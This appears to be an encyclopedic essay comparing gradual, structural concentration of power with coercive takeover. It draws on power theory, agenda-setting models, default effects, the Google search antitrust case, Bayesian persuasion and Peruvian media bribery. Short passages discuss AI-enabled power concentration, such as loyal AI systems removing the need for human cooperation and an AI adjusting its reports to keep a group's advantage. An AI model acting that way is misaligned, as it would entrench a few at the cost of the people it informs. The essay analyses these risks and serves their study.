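# Gradual concentration of power through control of defaults, information and coordination, compared with coercive takeover

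## Taking power by force and gaining it by degrees

Power becomes concentrated when a small group comes to make the decisions that a much larger number of people have to live with. This can happen quickly and violently, as when officers send tanks to the parliament and the radio station, arrest the ministers and announce a new government. It can also happen slowly, without anyone giving an order, as a group gains control of the forms that people sign, the reports they read and the meetings where they might object. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s over whether this quieter control counts as power, and how researchers could show that it exists. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the question, because AI systems may come to do much of the informing, advising and organising that such control depends on.

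In a coercive takeover, someone seizes control of an institution by force, by the threat of force or by openly breaking its rules, as in a coup. Structural control is power over the rules, channels and standard options within which other people choose. Someone making a threat has to tell the victim what to do and what the penalty for refusing is, whereas someone with structural control can change people's options, or what they know about them, and let them choose without addressing anyone.

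### The growers and the clearing house

The following example and its figures are invented. A hundred fruit growers sell their crop through a shared clearing house, an office that stores the fruit, finds buyers and passes on the money. Each grower delivers 1,000 crates a season and buyers pay $10 a crate, so each grower sells $10,000 worth of fruit and $1 million passes through the house. Five of the growers run the house. They write the standard contract that every grower signs, issue the market reports and convene the meetings. The other ninety-five gave them these tasks because somebody had to do them, and the five do them competently.

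Suppose that in harvest week the five lock the warehouse and announce that no grower's fruit will leave until that grower hands over a tenth of the season's sales. If everyone pays, the five collect $1,000 from each of the ninety-five, or $95,000. But by noon every grower knows what the five have done and can see that the neighbours know too. The growers can call the police, cut the padlock or telephone the buyers.

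Suppose instead that the five add a clause to next season's contract form. It sets aside one per cent of sales for a "quality fund", which the five run and spend on their own orchards. The clause costs each of the other growers $100 a season and brings in $9,500, or $1,900 for each of the five. They need ten seasons to collect what the padlock would have brought them in one week. Any grower may strike out the clause, but few read it. No rule of the house forbids the change, since the members left the wording of the form to the five.

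Locking the warehouse is a coercive takeover on a very small scale, while the new clause works through structural control. Both are cases of extraction, a transfer of value or influence that the losers would refuse if they were informed and able to act together. If the fund paid for a cold store that raised everyone's prices, and the growers would have voted for it after a full discussion, the same one per cent would be an ordinary fee. The wording of the clause isn't enough to tell a fee from extraction. The difference depends on what the growers would have done in circumstances that never arose, and much of the dispute over less overt forms of power is about whether anyone can know that.

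The five also form a coalition, meaning a group of people, organisations or AI systems that acts for a shared advantage, with or without an explicit agreement. They count as a coalition if each of them finds the clause convenient and none objects to it.

Including AI systems in the definition needs some defence. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that certain advanced systems are already centres of power, because they screen job applicants, decide on loans and select the information people see, all with little human involvement. It proposes treating such systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, on the basis of what they do rather than whether they are conscious or persons. The argument is largely conceptual, as the paper acknowledges, and a system can greatly affect people's lives without acting for a shared advantage.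 An AI system that drafts the growers' market reports as the five instruct is their instrument, but it would be a member of the coalition if it adjusted its own conduct from one report to the next to maintain the advantage.

### What counts as power

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance of people to realise their own will in a social action "even against the resistance of others", in the translation quoted by Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, a page on a University of California website. Most later definitions descend from his. In 1957 the American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote more plainly that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, stay close to Weber, defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over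 the resistance of others.

The words "even" and "including" allow for power that meets no resistance, as in the growers' case, where nobody resisted the clause because nobody had read it. The definitions also treat power as an ability. In a much-disputed 1974 essay, the political theorist Steven Lukes wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. In the second edition, *Power*, Lukes (2005) calls this a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use, and because a person can be powerful by advancing other people's interests. Domination is therefore only one kind of power. In the growers' case, this means that the five had power from the day they received their three tasks, before they took any money, and would still have it if they ran the house generously for thirty years.

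Power can secure compliance in several ways, some easier to notice than others. Lukes adopts distinctions made by the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. In coercion, A secures B's compliance by threatening to deprive B of something. Force removes B's choice between complying and refusing. In manipulation, which Bachrach and Baratz class as an aspect of force, B complies without recognising where the demand comes from or exactly what it is. The locked warehouse is coercion as long as the growers can still pay or refuse, and would become force if the five drove off with the fruit. The clause in the new form is manipulation for a grower who signs without reading it.

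### Winning, blocking and shaping

Dahl wanted to measure power without relying on reputation or rumour. As Lukes recounts, he studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s, in the fields of urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision he recorded whose proposals passed, who vetoed the proposals of others and who lost, and he ranked those with the largest share of successes as most influential. Different people won in different fields, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ruled the city. His method can detect one form of power, winning an open decision. Its merits are that other researchers can repeat the count and that the result can contradict what the researcher expected.

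Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that the count leaves out issues that never come to a decision. A group also has power when it sustains values and rules of procedure that keep awkward matters out of public debate. When this works best, they add, there is no decision on a specific issue for a researcher to find. Dahl had observed that a citizens' commission in New Haven neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and he took this as a sign that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz wrote that it might just as plausibly show that the commission was so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose. The commission's record fits both readings, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

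Matthew Crenson, a political scientist, looked for this kind of power in the history of air pollution, and Lukes treats his work as the best model of how to study things that do not happen. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air, but East Chicago acted against the smoke in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, whereas several steel companies shared East Chicago. Crenson found that US Steel seldom intervened in Gary's debate. Its executives would agree that the air was terrible and then do nothing either way, and for a long time the expectation of what the company might do was enough to keep the issue from being raised. Through interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, he also found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. The comparison between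 Gary and East Chicago is suggestive but does not isolate US Steel's influence, because Gary also had a strong party organisation and East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. Lukes grants that a fuller explanation would need other factors.

In the clearing house, the five convene the meetings and can easily keep a matter from being decided by never putting it on the agenda, as they do with the quality fund.

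Lukes added a further form of power in his 1974 essay, and it has drawn most of the criticism. Bachrach and Baratz still looked for a grievance, spoken or suppressed, and held that a researcher who finds none must presume that people agree. Lukes objects that power may have produced the agreement. People may have no grievance because they can imagine no alternative to their position, or because they have learned to value it. In his view, the supreme exercise of power is getting others to want what one wishes them to want. If the growers came to believe, from years of market reports, that every well-run house has a quality fund, they might defend the fund against anyone who proposed to abolish it.

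Dahl's ally Nelson Polsby objected to this early on, arguing that an analyst who may assign "real" interests to people can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him, so no evidence could ever count against his theory. Lukes answers that the people concerned, never the analyst or the powerful, must identify their interests, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy. A claim that power has shaped people's wants therefore has to give grounds for thinking that they would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and name the mechanism that prevented them. Lukes looks for the grounds in moments when control loosens or people gain a way out. In India, for example, Untouchables converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered an escape from caste discrimination. These conversions count against the common view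 that the caste order rested on genuine consensus.

That is good evidence against a genuine consensus, but weaker evidence that power had shaped anyone's wants, since people who leave once they can may have wanted to leave all along. Lukes reprints the sociologist Charles Tilly's checklist of reasons why subordinate people comply. Several involve no shaping of desires, such as that resisting demands too much of them or that they get something in return for complying. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that mass consent has to rest on real material gains, because delusions do not last among so many people. The growers may put up with the five simply because the house sells their fruit. Votes, agendas and comparisons between similar places can support claims that a group has won decisions or kept matters from being decided. Claims that it has shaped what people want need more evidence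 than that, but usually have less.

### Power over the setting

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, developed a related idea about the world economy. She distinguished relational power, in which A gets B to do something, from structural power, "the power to decide how things shall be done", in a passage Gwynn quotes in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*. Those with structural power shape the frameworks within which states, companies and people deal with one another. Strange named four sources of it: control over security, over production, over credit, and over knowledge, beliefs and ideas. A more recent article, *Strangely Inspired*, defends a modified version of the scheme, partly on the grounds that the four sources interact.

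Strange's account corrects a bias in the debate over New Haven, which was all about what did or did not reach a city's political agenda. The growers' five could run fully open meetings and still hold a great deal of power if the house also lent the growers money for seed, because a grower in debt to the house cannot easily sell elsewhere. Strange's term is broader than structural control, which by definition excludes orders and threats. Her list includes control over security, which a group can use directly to make threats.

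### Acquisition, disempowerment, entrenchment

Stead and Hobbs are concerned with a far larger scale. Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three conditions, all of which must hold. AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with a commanding lead in AI has acquired power, but it falls outside the definition as long as most people keep their say or can win it back.

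They list mechanisms for each part. An actor may acquire power through unequal access to advanced models or to the chips and data centres that run them, or by benefiting more from AI than others can. Disempowerment may be political, economic, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). Under entrenchment, they point out that rulers have always needed generals, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Loyal AI systems could make that cooperation unnecessary.

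The definition describes an end state and doesn't specify how it comes about. Stead and Hobbs list coups, democratic backsliding (the step-by-step weakening of courts, elections and other checks by an elected government) and corporate capture of governing bodies under political disempowerment alone. An order can therefore meet the definition whether it began with military force or with contract forms. The definition does require somebody to end up dominant, so it excludes some versions of gradual disempowerment, those in which people lose influence to AI systems without any group seizing it.

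### Gradual, hidden, intended

Gradualness, secrecy and intent are independent of one another, though people who write about the slow route to power often assume that it is also secret and deliberate. An elected leader may weaken the courts over several terms in full view, and give speeches about it. The five growers could act just as gradually and openly by proposing a slightly higher fee at every annual meeting and recording it in the minutes.

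A sudden gain can stay hidden. The quality-fund clause is added to the contract in a single afternoon, but the others might not notice it for years. Stead and Hobbs divide the ways of gaining unequal access to AI into gradual, rapid and instantaneous ones, and they count assigning specific loyalties to AI systems as instantaneous. Whoever did that would gain control immediately, and the systems' users might see no change.

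The five could also gain this advantage without intending to. Suppose they write their market reports mostly about the varieties they grow, because they know those best. Buyers order according to the reports, and over ten seasons sales drift towards the five, who have neither concealed nor planned anything. *Two Faces of Power* allows for something like this, a form of domination that the dominant are not conscious of because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. Whether the five are cheating affects the remedy. Replacing them with honest members would work if they are, but the drift will return if it comes from leaving the reports to any five growers who know their own fruit best.

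For Lukes, whether an unplanned drift counts as an exercise of power depends on what the actor could have found out. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its managers did not know of the danger, since they could have tested for it. Cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. The growers' five keep the sales records, so by this test they have been exercising power since the first season in which they could have seen the drift in the figures.

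## Control of defaults and agendas

The five growers write the contract form, so they control a default, the outcome that takes effect when nobody makes an active choice. They also convene the meetings, which makes them the agenda setter, the party that decides which proposals come to a decision and in what order. Even if the other growers discover the quality fund, strike it out and pass a rule that the house may collect no levy without a majority vote, the five still draft the proposal that the members vote on. This alone can benefit them a good deal.

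### One proposal and a fallback

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled how much control over a proposal can affect the outcome of a vote. Their model is about local votes on public spending, such as the referendums in which many American districts approve their school budgets. A school superintendent proposes a budget, which voters can accept or reject, but nobody can offer them a different one. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback that the law usually fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or nothing. The model assumes a single vote in which everyone takes part. The superintendent knows what the voters want and tries to get the largest budget that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal do not assume bad motives, since a superintendent may believe that more schooling is good for the town.

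In the growers' case, suppose the levy is measured in dollars per grower per season, and each grower judges a levy only by its distance from his or her ideal, so that $10 too much is as bad as $10 too little. The median grower, ranked by ideal levy, wants $40. The five want $100. The five make one proposal, and if it fails, the fallback levy applies.

If the fallback is $20, the median grower is $20 short of her ideal of $40, so she will accept anything up to $60. (In the model, indifferent voters vote yes.) Everyone who wants more than $40 also prefers $60 to $20, which gives the five their majority. They propose $60 and win. In general, if the median voter's ideal is m and the fallback q is below it, the setter can win with a proposal as high as 2m − q, which is as far above m as q is below it. A setter whose own ideal is lower than that proposes the ideal.

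By the same formula, the five get a levy of $80 when the fallback is zero. When the fallback is $40, they get only $40, because the median grower already has what she wants and no majority will support a higher levy. If the fallback were $50, the five could do no better than keep it.

The median grower gains nothing from voting on the $80 levy, because it is exactly as far from her ideal as no levy at all. The five get the whole benefit of the agreement. She would do better if the house could collect $20 without a vote, since this higher fallback would reduce the approved levy from $80 to $60. Romer and Rosenthal point out the apparent paradox that a large majority of voters may be better off when the setter can impose some tax without their approval. They apply this to zero-base budgeting, a reform under which every government programme must periodically justify its spending from nothing.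 They argue that for programmes most legislators want to keep, a fallback of zero may strengthen the agency that the reform was meant to restrain.

The formula assumes that voters dislike a budget above their ideal as much as one equally far below it. Romer and Rosenthal show that, even without this assumption, lowering a fallback that is already below the median ideal never reduces the budget that passes, though the deciding voter may no longer be the median one. They illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money the department can get for a new one, and if the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a sum that every one of them would rather cut.

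The setter's advantage comes from the sole right to propose. If any grower could move an amendment, somebody would propose $40, which beats both $60 and $80. Romer and Rosenthal call the fallback a threat, but the five do not have to threaten anybody, because a rule they did not write fixes what happens after a rejection. If they could also choose the fallback, and decided that the house would not open without an approved levy, they would be much closer to the padlock on the warehouse.

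School finance in Oregon offered a test of the model. The amount a district could raise without a vote was tied to its spending in 1916, so in many districts the fallback was zero for reasons unrelated to current needs. Before 1987, a rejected levy often left a district with little or nothing to spend, but from 1987 to 1990 a new state rule left it with at least the previous year's budget in dollar terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the change sharply limited the setter's ability to use the fallback to win approval for relatively large budgets, as the model predicts. Because the rule changed for reasons outside any one superintendent's control, this is better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor districts would be. However, it comes from one state over a few years, and two of the three researchers devised the model. One of them, Rosenthal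 (1990), wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

### Several votes in a row

A levy is a single number, but most real decisions have several parts, and an agenda setter who can take a group through a series of votes may have much more room to steer the outcome. Suppose the clearing house has $90,000 left over at the end of a season. The growers fall into three blocs of about equal size, growing apples, pears and plums, and any two blocs can outvote the third. The five grow plums. They start from an equal split and put three proposals to the vote in turn, each against the previous winner.

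| | Apples | Pears | Plums | Blocs in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | |
| First proposal | $45,000 | $45,000 | $0 | apples, pears |
| Second proposal | $60,000 | $0 | $30,000 | apples, plums |
| Third proposal | $0 | $10,000 | $80,000 | pears, plums |

Everyone votes for the option that gives them more, and every proposal passes by two blocs to one. By the end, the plum growers have almost everything. The apple and pear growers, who together are a majority, would both prefer to return to the equal split, but the five close the meeting before they can vote on it.

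The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this result holds beyond the example. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey 1976) considers policies with two or more dimensions, such as the size of a levy and the share of it that goes to storage. Each voter votes for whichever policy lies closer to his or her ideal, without thinking about later rounds. If for every policy there is another that some majority prefers, then a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Someone who knows the voters' preferences and controls the order of voting can therefore lead them to any policy. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) weakened the assumptions, requiring only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters have preferences that coincide locally. The chain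 can then reach virtually any outcome, even one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

A policy that beats all others exists if the voters' ideals lie symmetrically around it, but in several dimensions that is rare. The series also relies on voters not looking ahead, since an apple grower who saw where it was heading would vote against the first proposal, tempting as it is. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who faces voters who do look ahead, and finds that she still gets her favourite outcome, whatever the original fallback was. She makes one proposal after another, fitting each to whatever the previous votes have left in place, and cannot promise anything about later proposals. The result needs a condition on preferences that holds for dividing money and for policies with several dimensions. The condition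 fails for the single levy, where a fallback of $40 stops the five however many proposals they make.

Other work suggests that results will be less drastic in practice. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, shows that a setter can move a group towards the centre of its members' ideals much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers meetings in which members vote on one dimension at a time. Each vote then resembles the vote on a single levy, which has a stable middle. The theorems describe what a setter could do with free choice of the order and a good knowledge of everyone's wishes. How much of this a real chairman can achieve depends on the rules of procedure, and therefore on who may change them.

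### Issues that nobody raises

*The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (Crenson, 1971) compares Gary with East Chicago. In Gary, US Steel's reputation seems to have kept air pollution off the city's agenda for years with hardly any action by the company, even though it had no right to decide what the city's politicians discussed.

The setter model helps to explain why silence was enough. The fallback in Gary was the status quo, which let the mills keep emitting smoke. US Steel therefore did not need to propose anything, whereas the five growers need a proposal when they want a higher levy. It only needed the people who could have proposed an ordinance to expect a hard fight and decide against it. A group that likes the fallback benefits whenever nobody proposes a change. Whether such a claim can be tested rigorously is disputed.

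### How strongly defaults hold

Defaults affect individuals much as fallbacks affect meetings, except that there may be no vote and people may never think about the matter. Some of the best evidence comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed the default in its retirement savings plan. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up to join. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically, putting 3 per cent of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they opted out. By the middle of 1999, 86 per cent of those hired in the year after the change belonged to the plan, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to join. A large share of the new members also kept both the 3 per cent rate and the money market fund, a combination that few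 earlier employees had chosen.

The gap between 49 and 86 per cent does not show which group had what it wanted. One way to find out is to remove the default and make people choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examines a company that had required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up themselves. Evidently, many of those outside the plan under the sign-up rule had never decided against joining.

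Defaults have a large average effect across many settings, but its size is uncertain. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. The effects varied widely and were stronger when people took the default as a recommendation. A grower who trusts the five may sign their form because it seems like a recommendation.

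Averages of this kind are too high if journals prefer to publish experiments that worked. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined over 200 studies of defaults, reminders, labels and similar devices and found an average effect of 0.43. In *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for results that had probably gone unpublished and estimated the average at 0.04. They also noted that the effects vary so much that some of these devices may well work. Their correction is a good reason to distrust 0.68 as a forecast for the next default. It is a weaker objection to the pension studies, which compare whole groups of employees under different rules and do not depend on averaging dozens of small experiments.

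### Google's place on the phone

Google paid more than $26 billion a year to be the preset search engine on phones, computers and browsers, according to PBS's *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case*. The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, restated the finding that Google's agreements with browser developers, device makers and wireless carriers had for more than a decade locked up the most efficient channels for reaching people who search.

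Google responds that people use its search engine because it is better. In its appeal, quoted in MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google argues that nobody has found "any evidence" that its customers would have chosen a rival without the agreements. It adds that Apple was free to promote other search engines and offers them in Safari's settings.

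Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that claim in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. In spring 2024 they used an online survey panel to recruit American adults who searched on a desktop or laptop. A browser extension recorded which search engine each participant used. The study lasted two months and 1,461 people completed it, 96 per cent of whom were Google users at the start. The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups.

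| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked which engine people wanted as their default and helped them set it | 2.5% in the last week |
| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 for using Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% in the last week |
| Default Change | Offered $10 for making Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 40% after four weeks |

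The Active Choice group's results support much of what Google says. When the researchers asked users to choose a search engine and removed the trouble of switching, only 1.2 per cent of Google users picked Bing. Defaults kept a larger share of Bing users on a search engine they did not prefer. Bing is preset in Microsoft's browser, Edge, and 14 per cent of Bing users switched to Google when asked to choose.

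But few of the people who chose Google knew much about the alternative. Among those who took $10 to use Bing for two weeks, a third kept it when the payments had stopped and the researchers asked them to choose. Of those who kept it and answered an exit survey, 66 per cent said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that Google's default position works mainly by keeping people from trying anything else. An active choice shows what people want given what they know, which the default has influenced for years.

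The Default Change group gives an idea of how much of this is inattention. Its figure of 40 per cent is not directly comparable with the 22 per cent in the Switch Bonus group, because more people accepted an offer that lasted only two days. After two months, people who had switched still made 46 per cent of their searches on Bing in the Default Change group, compared with 35 per cent in the Switch Bonus group, whose members had been reminded and given a new choice. When asked why they had stayed with Bing, 42 per cent of the Default Change group said that they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38 per cent said that they preferred it.

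### Quality, convenience and the size of the stakes

A default reflects quality to the extent that people would still choose it if they were paying attention and had tried the alternative. Allcott and colleagues fit a model of demand to their results and estimate that Bing's share of the American desktop market would rise from 11 to 24 per cent without inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs. On that estimate, most of Google's lead reflects genuine preference, but about thirteen percentage points of the market do not.

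Convenience explains why defaults can so easily change what many people use. Paying Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks was enough to raise Bing's share to 31 per cent, so a large minority of them hardly minded which engine they had. Such users can sensibly keep the default because they lose almost nothing by it, but their searches and the advertising go to the company that holds the default. In the model, removing all the frictions is worth only $6 a year to the average consumer. The growers' clause similarly brought a small loss to each signer and a much larger gain to the few who wrote the form, although in that case every signer was worse off.

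Whoever sets a default can also impose losses on people, who do not reliably correct a bad default even when it harms them. In the model, if Bing became the default on every browser, it would gain 39 percentage points, but consumers would lose $73 each a year because many would keep using Bing while strongly preferring Google.

The experiment leaves out phones, where switching search engines may be harder and where Google's agreement with Apple matters most. The participants were better educated and richer than Americans in general, and the Active Choice and Default Change groups had only 149 and 136 members. Microsoft supplied data, three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation. However, the researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting data, and they observed real searches over two months.

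### Choice screens and the court's remedies

The European Union has tried to deal with the problem by making people choose a search engine. After a 2018 case in which it fined Google several billion dollars, Android phones in Europe began to show users a choice screen, a menu of search engines to pick from. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), cited by Allcott and colleagues, compared search use before and after such measures and found that the European screen had small effects. The model from the American experiment also predicts a small effect, with a choice screen on Google's Chrome browser adding 1.3 points to Bing's share.

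A choice screen shown when someone first opens a browser cannot help people who have never used the alternatives. Allcott and colleagues therefore simulate a delayed version, in which every browser starts with Bing and asks the user to choose after some time. In the simulation, Google's share falls by 15 percentage points, and consumers are on average about as well off as before. This is a prediction from a model of two search engines, but it suggests that when users are asked to choose matters more than whether they are asked.

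The American court did not order choice of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* reports that the September 2025 decision bars Google from making exclusive agreements to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or AI products. Google may still pay to be the default if the payment does not depend on exclusivity and the agreement lasts no more than a year. The court refused to ban payments because a ban would harm the device makers, carriers and browser developers that receive them. The one-year limit also covers agreements that make Google's AI app the default, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that it will give rivals in generative AI a regular chance to compete to be the default.

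Critics doubt that rivals can outbid Google. Sharma (2025) argues in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough* that the remedies will not open up the market while Google can keep paying for defaults. The experiment partly supports this, because a default that Google buys for a year keeps people from trying other engines during that year, just as an exclusive default did. How much the new freedom helps will depend on whether companies such as Apple use it to put another engine in front of their customers.

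The court also ordered Google to share search data with competitors. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to this data would raise the rate at which Bing's users click on a result from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, with almost no effect on market shares. They consider these estimates more speculative than the rest of their work, and the estimates do not cover AI companies, which Google wants to exclude from the data sharing. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports that by November 2026 the technical committee overseeing the remedies had advised that Google could safely supply search results to AI companies.

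The remedies took effect in February 2026, but as of May Google had not yet had to hand over any data because the committee was still working out the terms. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling. The Justice Department and the states have defended it and have asked the court to consider banning the payments after all (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). The states argue in a filing that Google otherwise stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

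## Control of information

The five growers control the contract form, the agenda and the reports that the other members read. Suppose the members take the form and the agenda away from them, so that anyone may propose a project for the house to pay for and a majority decides. The five keep only the job of investigating each project and reporting what they find.

### Steering a vote without lying

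The five own the firm that does the building, so they profit from every project, good or bad. Everyone knows from experience that about 30% of projects are worthwhile. Members approve a project if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being worthwhile. Without more information about a project, they put the chance at 30% and reject it.

A thorough investigation would show which projects are worthwhile, and the members would approve 30 out of every 100. The five can get more approved by choosing a laxer test, which every worthwhile project and three-sevenths of the poor ones pass. They tell the members exactly how the test works and report every result truthfully. Out of 100 projects, 30 worthwhile ones and 30 poor ones pass.

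| | Worthwhile | Poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A member who hears that a project has passed can apply Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The chance that the project is worthwhile is now

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough, so the members approve 60 projects although they know that only 30 are worthwhile. The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), whose example is a prosecutor choosing which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

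No other test would get more than 60 projects approved, because members will approve projects only if at least half of those approved are worthwhile, and only 30 are. If each project has a starting probability p of being worthwhile and members require a probability of t, the five can win approval for at most a share p/t of projects. If members required 0.75 instead of 0.5, that maximum would fall from 60 to 40 per cent.

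The members gain nothing from the test. By following it instead of rejecting everything, they get 30 worthwhile projects but also pay for 30 poor ones. A member who approves a project with an even chance of being worthwhile must regard missing a good project and funding a poor one as equally bad. The five therefore take the whole benefit of the information, as they did with the $80 levy.

The advantage of the five also depends on what the members believe before they receive a report. If seven projects in ten were worthwhile, the members would approve every project without a report, and the five would do best to investigate none of them.

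### Commitment and competition

The calculation assumes that the five and the members start from the same estimate, that the members revise it correctly and say yes when the chances are even, and that they have no other source of information. It also assumes that the five commit to a test before they know the results and cannot hide or alter a result afterwards. Otherwise they would want to announce a pass for every project, and the members would expect this and ignore the announcements.

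Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is less demanding than it seems. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone. The result also holds if the sender can conceal findings, provided that listeners know which test he ran and can verify what he reports. Even when a sender cannot commit at all, the model gives an upper limit, so the five could not win more than 60 approvals on average, however they communicated.

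A rival source can do far more damage to the scheme, because members are evenly balanced between approving and rejecting a project that passes. Suppose some growers oppose all spending and run a second test on the 60 projects that passed. It identifies two of the worthwhile projects with certainty but does not sort the rest. Of the other 58, 28 are worthwhile and 30 are poor, so the members reject all 58. The five would have done better to publish a thorough investigation at the start, which would have won them 30 approvals and left no doubt for their opponents to exploit.

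*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that greater competition tends to increase the information that senders reveal, if each can choose any test, including one that builds on the tests of others. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye) reports a laboratory experiment on this. A single sender used a noisy test and the receivers followed his suggestions, much as the theory predicts. Two competing senders together revealed more. However, a second source does not help the growers if it also profits from building, or if the five can buy it.

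### The price of television in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, spent heavily on bribing judges, politicians and media owners on behalf of President Alberto Fujimori. He kept signed contracts, receipts and videotapes of himself handing over the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records for 1998 to 2000 to compare how much he paid each group.

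| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges |
| Main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is partly a guess because the records are incomplete, but the gap between television and the rest is too large for that to matter. Channel 2 signed a contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. It also agreed to air nothing about presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval.

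McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. They explain the large bribes to channel owners mainly by the owners' bargaining power. They also consider whether owners needed larger bribes because they were richer than judges, but point out that the channels were deep in debt. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members, so none of them could ask for much. He bribed twelve who changed parties and five who stayed in theirs and informed for him. But he needed every widely watched television channel, since a single unbribed one could broadcast what the others left out, so each owner could hold out for a high price.

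This explanation weakens the inference that television mattered most because it cost the most. If Montesinos had needed every judge, he would have had to pay judges more too, even though they would have been no better at restraining him. McMillan and Zoido give a separate reason for thinking that television mattered most, which is that citizens learn from a broadcast both what the government has done and that other citizens know it.

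The way the regime ended supports them. Montesinos had not bribed Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman to change sides, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. The other channels then broadcast it too, although Montesinos threatened their owners, and the government soon fell.

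Montesinos also used coercion when bribery failed. In 1997, Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, began to broadcast investigations of the intelligence service. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which the law required of television owners, and a compliant judge gave control of the channel to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. These actions led to demonstrations in Lima and condemnation from the US House of Representatives. Bribery usually caused Montesinos less trouble, but Ivcher's case gave the other owners a reason to accept bribes.

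### Rulers who depend on seeming competent

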